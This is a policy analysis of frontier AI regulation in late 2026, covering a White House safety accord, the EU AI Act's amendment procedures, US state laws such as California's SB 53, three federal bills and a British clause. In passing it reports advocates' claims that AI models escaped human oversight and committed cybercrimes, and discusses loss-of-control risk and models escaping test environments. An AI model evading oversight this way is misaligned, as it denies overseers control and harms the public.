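On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on the safety of advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon have not. The accord contains four commitments but no dates, and Trump called it "morally binding".

In October 2026 Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including the risk of losing control of models. It also assigned Emil Michael, one of its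 vice chairs, to build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but according to the White House, they did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

On December 3 the White House published the first deadlines. By December 31 each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

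### Are voluntary agreements good enough?

The administration can fairly say that the agreements produced results while Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Officials limited the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic letter and lifted the limit 12 days later. A notice-and-comment rule begun in June would probably still have been a draft in December. The accord took longer, more than two months from signature to the first set of dates, but that is still quick for commitments on auditing and board oversight.

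Consent can also bring the government better information. Developers know their models best, and one that shares a model willingly may explain its weaknesses instead of handing over only what the law requires, as Boeing did when it kept a crucial test result from the FAA. But after the letter to Anthropic, this consent is less free than it looks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. That describes early access to new models fairly well, but it goes a little too far for the accord, because at least two large AI companies have not signed it.

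Officials can correct an unpublished framework or a list of partners in an afternoon, but they will hear about mistakes mainly from the few companies that know the terms. A hospital that the government leaves off a list of trusted partners has no established way to appeal, and may never learn that it was considered. The outside auditors could help, but a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. None of the accord's deadlines is for finishing an audit, and there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

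Large developers or the White House could capture the process for their own benefit. Large developers that helped shape it know what officials will ask for, while a new competitor has to guess. A White House that approves partner lists in private could favor a friend. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework there might be none even if it had.

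The accord is more democratically accountable than the framework. The public knows who signed it and can see on January 1 whether each company has announced a timeline for its safety controls. Voters have nothing comparable to check in the framework, and legislators cannot easily amend or repeal terms they have not seen. Some members of Congress want to write the government's power over model releases into law, which would at least open those terms to debate. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* accepts voluntary commitments as a start but warns that relying on them indefinitely could mean a decade of promises with "no enforceable accountability".

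## The EU AI Act: a law the Commission can partly amend

The White House kept its framework for testing new models secret, so outsiders could not see how officials might change it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, specifies which rules officials may change and who can stop them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can update certain technical details by itself, but a change can be blocked by either the elected European Parliament or the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments vote. By late November 2026 the Commission had not changed the two most important details, although experts and governments had urged it to change one of them. Parliament and the Council had meanwhile amended the Act through ordinary legislation in about eight months.

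### What the Commission can change

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behavior. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, and an annex lists many of these under eight areas. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. A model presumptively belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. (Some US state laws use 10^26.)

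The Commission can change the compute threshold and the high-risk list by delegated act, an EU rule that amends "non-essential" parts of a law. This is a standing delegation, like the DEA's power to ban new drugs. Article 97 sets out the procedure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XI*). The Commission consults experts from each national government, adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. To object, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, or 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments, which must together represent at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Neither can edit the text, and if neither objects, the act takes effect.

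Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, though this doesn't affect acts already in force. The power lasts five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal at least three months before it ends.

| Part of the Act | How it changes | Record to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (Article 51) | Delegated act | Unchanged |
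| High-risk uses within the eight areas (Article 7) | Delegated act | Unchanged |
| Criteria for designating individual models (Article 52) | Delegated act | Low priority in the Commission's 2026 plans |
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Experts and companies redraft it, and the Commission assesses it | First version ten weeks late |
| Technical standards (Article 40) | European standards bodies write them | More than a year late |
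| Banned uses, new high-risk areas, start dates | Ordinary legislation | Amended once, in July 2026 |

As in shipping, silence counts as consent, but under the AI Act the elected European Parliament can block a change by itself. The US Congress has had no equivalent power since the Supreme Court struck down one-house vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

The Commission normally publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of comments, and the steps after drafting take at least four months in total. That is slower than a letter from the Commerce Secretary but much faster than the three years the Act itself took.

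### How general-purpose models entered the draft

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, classified AI systems by their intended use. A model that can write software, grade essays and answer medical questions had no obvious place in that scheme. National governments started discussing the problem later that year. The Council adopted its position on December 6, 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to settle most of the details later.

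ChatGPT made the gap harder to ignore. In June 2023 Parliament voted for specific duties on "foundation models", its name for large general-purpose models. That November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct, after lobbying by the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. In December negotiators compromised on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

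Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, sees this late addition as proof that lawmakers cannot predict AI well enough to write lasting rules (*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, 2025). One could also argue that lawmakers could make the addition only because the Act had not yet passed.

The Commission could not have used a delegated act to write a chapter of new duties, and adding uses to the high-risk list would not have helped with a model that has no particular use. Parliament and the Council could still have added the duties after the Act was finished, since they later amended it within months and even added new bans. But the open negotiation helped, because the three governments that disliked binding duties also wanted the rest of the law and so had a reason to compromise. If the Act had already been in force, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment, and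 opponents could simply have blocked it.

### A threshold that everyone discusses

The negotiators expected the 10^25 threshold to go out of date. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that training a model at that threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and that the Commission could adjust the threshold so that it continued to identify the most advanced models.

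By July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, also favored a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission planned to brief governments that September. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April 2026, the Commission still had not committed to a change, though tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The official online text still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November (European Commission, *Article 51*).

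A delegated act begun in July 2025 could have taken effect by the following spring, even if Parliament or the Council had extended the deadline, so the procedure doesn't explain this delay. The Commission may have hesitated because the threshold could be too low or too high. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed 10^25, which is a reason to raise it. But more efficient training methods are a reason to lower it or to measure something else. Under Article 51, the Commission must consider both trends. A higher threshold might also exempt the European companies whose governments were asking for it. Some caution was therefore sensible, but sixteen months without a decision is harder to defend.

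The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" but sets no deadline. Another EU law required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals in pesticides and disinfectants by December 2013. The Commission missed that deadline, Sweden sued, and an EU court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to prove that a change was necessary.

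An outdated threshold does less harm than it might, because the Commission can make exceptions for individual models. Guidelines from July 2025 confirm that a developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

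A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt the Commission to act. Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority of its members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. The panel gives outside experts a formal way to report an error, which the secret American framework does not appear to offer, but it can only flag particular models or advise on the rules. Any change is up to the Commission.

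### The code of practice

The Act states developers' duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, in general terms. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. Experts and companies can revise the code without a vote in Parliament or the Council, so it may be the fastest part of the system to update.

The Commission missed the May 2, 2025 deadline that Article 56 set for the code. It published the first version on July 10, 23 days before the duties began to apply, and its guidelines for developers on July 18. This left companies little time to prepare, although the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026.

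Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in April 2025 that big developers had attended separate workshops with the experts, while most civil society groups had fewer chances to speak. The drafters needed developers' technical knowledge, but the March 2025 draft had also moved large-scale discrimination from the risks developers must assess to a list of optional ones, despite protests from civil society groups.

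Industry did not get everything it wanted. The final code requires developers to assess the risk that people will lose control of a model, and in many cases to let outside evaluators test it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused, saying it went beyond the Act. This record is stronger evidence of unequal access than of regulatory capture.

The code also has less legal force than the Act's drafters planned. Originally, the Commission could approve it by a formal act that made it valid throughout the EU. The 2026 amendments removed that power on the ground that the code has "limited legal effect". The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

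### Late standards and an early review

Technical standards do for high-risk systems roughly what the code does for general-purpose models. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the AI standards by April 30, 2025. They missed that date by more than a year, and in July 2026 Parliament and the Council were still citing the delay. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the committee responsible for the standards worked for companies or consultancies.

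The Commission was also late with its own guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Act required them by February 2, 2026, but the Commission was still preparing them in May.

The Commission must also review the high-risk list and the banned uses every year, under Article 112. Broader reviews come later, including one by August 2028 on whether to add high-risk areas and one of the whole Act by August 2029. The first annual report, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on May 20, 2026, more than nine months after the Act's first anniversary. Officials reviewed 3,791 reported AI incidents, but the newest dated from May 2025, a year before the report. They also consulted national governments and received 547 responses from companies, civil society and others. About a fifth of respondents suggested additions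 to the high-risk list.

The Commission proposed no change to the list. Most governments had told it that a change would be premature because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. That is a fair reason to wait, but each postponement of the rules also delays the evidence needed to correct them.

Some of the suggestions concerned risks that have since become more pressing. One government raised the idea of banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought other EU laws probably covered this and said it would monitor the issue. It collected these views in mid-2025, many months before Anthropic announced how capable its Mythos model was at hacking.

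The one gap the report identified was that nothing in the Act clearly banned systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Only legislation can add a ban, and Parliament and the Council were already working on one.

### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main purpose was to postpone the high-risk duties, most of which were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply without standards, and many governments had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission has no delegated power to change the Act's start dates, so the postponement needed ordinary legislation.

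Negotiators expected to agree in late April 2026, but a dispute over products already covered by other EU safety laws delayed the agreement, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on June 29, as Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the duties would have started. Final approval came just over seven months after the proposal, which is very quick for EU legislation. The approaching deadline helped, because companies would have faced duties without standards if the negotiations had failed.

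The Commission proposed that the duties for the listed high-risk uses start six months after it confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can plan around fixed dates, and the Commission cannot move them under pressure. But if the standards are late again, only another law can postpone the duties.

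The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems designed to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also banned systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The bans have applied since December 2, 2026.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause, but four and a half months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. Banks welcomed the proposal (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The sequence suggests that lobbying worked, but the missing standards would have been a good reason for some delay even if no company had complained.

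More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of digital amendments, which they called the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They did not stop the delay, but Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's proposals. For example, the Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems in high-risk areas that the companies consider exempt. The final law keeps the public register but asks for less information. It also keeps a weaker version of companies' duty to help their staff understand AI.

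### Too rigid, or in retreat?

The Commission describes the Act as "flexible and future-proof" because it can adapt the details while keeping the main principles. Schrepel argues that the Act is neither, because only the Commission can start a revision, yearly reviews are too slow for AI, and regulators do not receive machine-readable data. He would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review once a measurable limit is passed.

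Schrepel is wrong that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them. Article 7 lets it remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall. His main criticism holds up better, because the Commission alone could decide whether to update the compute threshold and it left the question open for more than a year. More ways to trigger a review would probably not have helped, since governments and experts had already asked for one. A deadline for the Commission to change the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it would have addressed the problem more directly.

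Critics of the postponement have the opposite worry, that the EU changes its rules too readily when companies complain. For high-risk uses, the postponement can fairly be called a retreat. The Omnibus states that its changes do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks. That may be true once the high-risk duties apply, but someone rejected by faulty hiring software in early 2027 will not have their protection. The delay also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the duties start must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies therefore gained 16 more months to sell hiring software and similar systems that may never have to meet the rules.

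The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of frontier model developers, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, as planned. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the time (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Future Society and two other civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, to fine developers or remove their models from the market. They also asked the EU to check developers' claims for itself, including how much computing power they use, because the Act's most demanding duties depend largely on what developers declare.

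## Laws and bills that would let regulators revise frontier AI rules

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold by itself but has not done so yet. California's law sets a higher threshold, which only the legislature can change. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and three proposals in Congress would give the Commerce Department much more discretion. The British government has asked Parliament for power to inspect and test models made abroad.

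### California's yearly recommendations

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a report with each new model above that threshold and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

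Companies write the most detailed rules themselves. A large developer can rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No government could revise a rule that easily, but the company also decides whether to make its rules stricter or looser. The state can fine a developer for ignoring its framework but has little power to make it adopt a stricter one.

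*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this arrangement. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act early, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they have much of the expertise, and it requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use later. Much still depends on how the state applies the law, including how detailed it expects the frameworks to be and how officials sort the incident reports. Few people know enough to advise on this. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another Anthropic.

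State officials can change very little by themselves. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of California's if the federal one is about as strict. Each year, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and recommends changes to the legislature. It must consider federal and international standards and advice from academics, companies, open-source developers and other governments. It must also prefer simple definitions that a developer can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify.

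California issued its first recommendations on November 18, 2026, six weeks before the deadline. They have no legal effect unless both houses pass a bill and the governor signs it.

### A threshold that most new Claude models fall below

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic also said that public estimates of its training compute had usually been too high.

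If Anthropic counted operations as the law does, including those from later fine-tuning, SB 53's model-specific duties do not apply to most of its new models. The company would not have to publish a report when it released such a model, and it might not have to report an incident involving one. Anthropic publishes detailed reports anyway, so the public has probably lost little so far. But Anthropic could stop, and a more secretive competitor could train models below the threshold without telling anyone. The law would not cover a developer that never crossed the threshold, however capable its models were.

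California could correct the threshold by several routes.

| Route | Votes needed | New threshold in force |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency bill | Two-thirds of each house | Possibly spring 2027 |
| Ordinary bill in 2027 | Majority of each house | January 1, 2028 |
| Ordinary bill after the next yearly recommendations | Majority of each house | January 1, 2029 |

The new legislature meets on December 7, 2026. A bill normally has to wait 30 days before a committee can hear it, so hearings could start in early January. With an urgency clause, the new threshold would apply as soon as the governor signed the bill. Without one, legislators would have until about mid-September to pass it and the governor until about mid-October to sign it, and the bill would take effect the following January.

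The ordinary route would therefore take almost 13 months from Anthropic's disclosure, about as long as the median major federal rule in the Cato Institute's sample. That pace is realistic, since SB 53 took nearly nine months from introduction to signature and three more to take effect. But Anthropic published its figures 16 days after California issued its recommendations. If legislators wait for the department to consider those figures in its next recommendations, due by January 1, 2028, the correction will probably take more than two years.

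A regulator with delegated power could act sooner than a legislature. California agencies normally allow at least 45 days for comments on a proposed regulation, but in an emergency they can adopt one within weeks, and it lasts for 180 days. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that legislatures should usually let an agency define a frontier model for this reason. Its example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built one of the world's best reasoning models on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

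Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a definition that officials could update. Winter and Bullock think its drafters probably added the dollar figure to reassure startups that the law would affect only very large businesses. That reassurance has some value because founders can plan around a number that only the legislature can change.

Choosing a replacement for the 10^26 threshold is also hard. The EU's lower threshold is going out of date too. California could base the definition on tests of what models can do, but developers cannot know the results before training, and SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply in advance. The state could instead cover all the advanced models of any company above a certain size, but that would leave out a small company with a dangerous model.

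Any measure the state chooses will depend heavily on what developers report. Outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's compute, so they were unlikely to notice that its new models had fallen below the threshold.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. It also creates an office to oversee developers, housed in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules to carry out the act. New York agencies normally take comments on a proposed rule for at least 60 days, but they can issue an emergency rule that takes effect at once and lapses after 90 days unless they renew it.

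New York can therefore correct some details faster than California. But the office cannot change what the statute sets, such as the 72-hour deadline. Companies can challenge the office's rules in state court, and the legislature can overrule them.

Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to be audited every year from 2028. An auditor may notice when a company stops following its own framework, which would give legislators better evidence than the company's own account. Changing the law would still take time. An Illinois bill that passes by the end of May normally takes effect the next January, and one that passes later needs the votes of three-fifths of each house to take effect before the following June.

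AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a fair defense of these laws as a first step, because a duty to publish a safety plan goes out of date more slowly than a list of required tests. But a company can disclose a serious risk and still release the model. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen in urging the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to remain free to go further.

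### Three federal bills

Congress has been slower than the states. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

One of the main proposals began in June as a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It appeared soon after the Illinois bill and Trump's executive order on frontier models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The draft would have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, permanent by law and had the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could also override the frontier laws of all three states. In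 *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose requirements vary by developer size. The original bill aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it so that states can keep stronger laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

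Two rival proposals came out in the first week of December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Targeted News Service carried both announcements. The table relies mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer.

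| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Regulator | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Main control | Binding federal safety standards | Federal approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
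| Power to stop a model | The Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency order | The regulator can refuse approval | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

None of these proposals will become law soon. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, dies, and its sponsors must introduce it again. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. When Beyer released its outline, he said the sponsors wanted more advice from experts.

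All three proposals would put the regulator in a department whose secretary the President can dismiss at any time, though after *Trump v. Slaughter* an independent commission would not be much better protected.

The MONITOR Act would go furthest in controlling releases, since developers would need permission for each advanced model. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalizing the White House's current practice, which Conner calls a "de facto" licensing system. A statute would make the terms public, but licensing makes a regulator's errors more damaging, because a slow or overcautious office would hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones.

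### What the SAFE AI Act would let officials change

The SAFE AI Act would give CAISI unusually broad standing authority. CAISI could apply safety standards, make a developer set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources it uses to develop them, and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They describe the draft as the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

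After *West Virginia v. EPA*, Congress would need to clearly authorize such limits. Even then, CAISI would have to issue binding rules through notice and comment unless Congress provided otherwise, which could slow changes to its standards. Technical guidance could change faster but would not be binding by itself. Jacobs said the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes", but that will depend on which decisions CAISI can make without a new rule.

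Government evaluators working inside AI companies would help here if they noticed early that a standard was failing. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, because an unreleased model can do damage if it escapes its test environment, or help a company build the next model.

The other two bills rely on outside verifiers. The June draft had already defined an "independent verification organization", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Private organizations can hire faster than the government and pay more. But they may depend on the companies they check for income, a milder form of the problem the FAA had when Boeing's own employees certified the 737 MAX. A government office that licenses and supervises the verifiers could reduce that risk, but the office would need much of the verifiers' expertise. In *With AI Rapidly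 Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff called "truly independent monitors" inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions.

Reliable methods are also scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) studied a federal framework proposed by OpenAI that included evaluations of severe risks and outside audits. It found that the framework's most important requirements depended on methods that do not yet exist. Without a way to measure the danger, neither government nor private evaluators can tell whether a model is safe enough.

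### Emergency orders now, standards later

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, which is very unlikely, those measures would not apply until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills but call this delay its biggest problem.

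Part of the delay is hard to avoid. CAISI would have to hire evaluators, agree on secure access to models, and write standards for risks that it cannot yet measure well. Even with decades of experience and a presidential order to hurry, the NRC expects to need about 21 months for its main reactor licensing rule. But Congress could make companies report incidents and admit government evaluators within weeks, before the new standards are written. CAISI could then use the reports and evaluations to write them.

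The early emergency power is the most useful part of the bill and the easiest to abuse. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as "targeted" authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement promises due process but gives no time limit for an order, no deadline for an appeal and no expiry date for the power itself.

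Those details would decide whether the new power was better than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. A company might lose its main product for months while it waited for a hearing. If orders lapsed after 30 days, for example, the Secretary would have to gather evidence and defend it to extend one. A judge could review the evidence privately if publishing it would help attackers. Congress would also need to restrict export control letters, or a Secretary who found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to using them.

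### Britain's late amendment

In mid-October 2026 the British government added a clause on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical article in UnHerd, Smith (2026) explains that an AI developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data center relies on its model, wherever the developer is based. The government could then inspect the company, test its systems, require it to test its models, and sanction it if it refused.

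Ministers would have very broad discretion over when to use these powers, so they could respond quickly to a new danger, or change their demands if a test proved useless, without another Act of Parliament. The link to essential services limits the clause less than it seems to, because so many companies now use the same few models.

Smith objects mainly that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left October 26 as probably the only real chance for either House to examine it. The complaint is serious because Parliament can rarely amend the rules that ministers later make under such a power, and so needs enough time to examine the power itself.

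Smith also fears that British users will get new models late. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. The British delays happened without this clause, so they are weak evidence of what it would do, but the higher EU figure suggests that stricter rules might lead developers to delay or withhold more models. Britain is also in a weak position to punish a developer that refuses a test, because it has no leading general-purpose developer of its own and its companies depend on foreign models.

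### Building capacity before writing rules

Winter and Bullock published their essay in April 2026, before the letter to Anthropic and most of these bills. They propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend whatever it takes to be able to regulate well later. They start from the possibility that AI could, within ten years, transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, so detailed rules written today may be wrong. But building a competent regulator takes years, so governments cannot wait to start until the dangers are obvious.

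Winter and Bullock would begin by having companies publish what they safely can and report sensitive details to a federal agency. Independent auditors would check that companies followed their own safety plans, and employees who revealed a serious danger would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. Winter and Bullock also want governments to test models themselves, share results with allies, help companies protect their models from theft, and pay enough to recruit people from leading AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, and they consider even that far too little.

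A legislature or agency could write an "if-then" rule in advance, with a requirement that applies only when something specified happens, such as a model passing a dangerous capability test. Winter and Bullock would also let agencies update definitions, with Congress and the White House overseeing them. They oppose overriding state laws before a federal replacement exists, because Congress struggles to pass laws and the gap could last for years.

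They argue that almost any realistic spending on this would be worthwhile, even if it had a 95 percent chance of being wasted, because so much is at stake. That goes too far, since the same reasoning would justify nearly any program with a small chance of helping, and a government still has to choose which evaluators to hire and which tests to fund. Their more modest claim is convincing, because a regulator that understands the technology should make fewer mistakes whether it imposes strict rules or very few.

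### Does the plan suit the companies?

A company that wants to avoid binding standards can support reporting and evaluations without taking on much work. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as negligible, estimating that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to that rule but did not oppose the basic idea. In September 2026, OpenAI also endorsed the outside audits in the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

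Companies may support regulation partly to influence what it requires. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that passing it could prevent stricter laws.

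But the measures Winter and Bullock propose would also reduce the companies' advantage over the government, because a regulator with its own testers and protected informants is harder to mislead than the FAA was. The plan would also leave state laws in place until Congress had a replacement, which many in the industry did not want. The objection is stronger against a politician who offers reporting and evaluations instead of standards and has no plan for responding to a bad test result.

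### Does it wait too long?

Groups such as ARI think there is already enough evidence to justify binding standards. Their September letter cites that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They also complain that companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. On this view, a government that is still building capacity in 2027 will be regulating outdated systems.

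Winter and Bullock wrote that binding rules might become necessary earlier if serious risks to the public appeared, and they would keep if-then rules ready for that. Three months later, Bullock was urging Congress to fix and pass the Great American AI Act. Winter and Bullock would also reply that a hurried standard does not help if the regulator cannot tell whether companies meet it, the gap that the Institute for Security and Technology found in OpenAI's proposal.

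Deciding when to stop waiting is harder. "If it becomes clear that regulation is needed" is a poor trigger because companies, officials and campaigners will disagree about what is clear. A measurable trigger is better, but someone still has to run the test and accept the result. The European Commission could change its compute threshold "when necessary" but still had not decided whether to do so after more than a year of requests. An if-then rule would work best if it took effect automatically and officials had to publicly explain any suspension.

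### Does it give the government too much power?

A government with skilled evaluators and detailed reports from every leading developer could use them to punish critics or help its friends. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock did not propose wider emergency powers, although much of the earlier literature on AI governance had focused on such powers. They cite the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, in which they think the administration abused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies.

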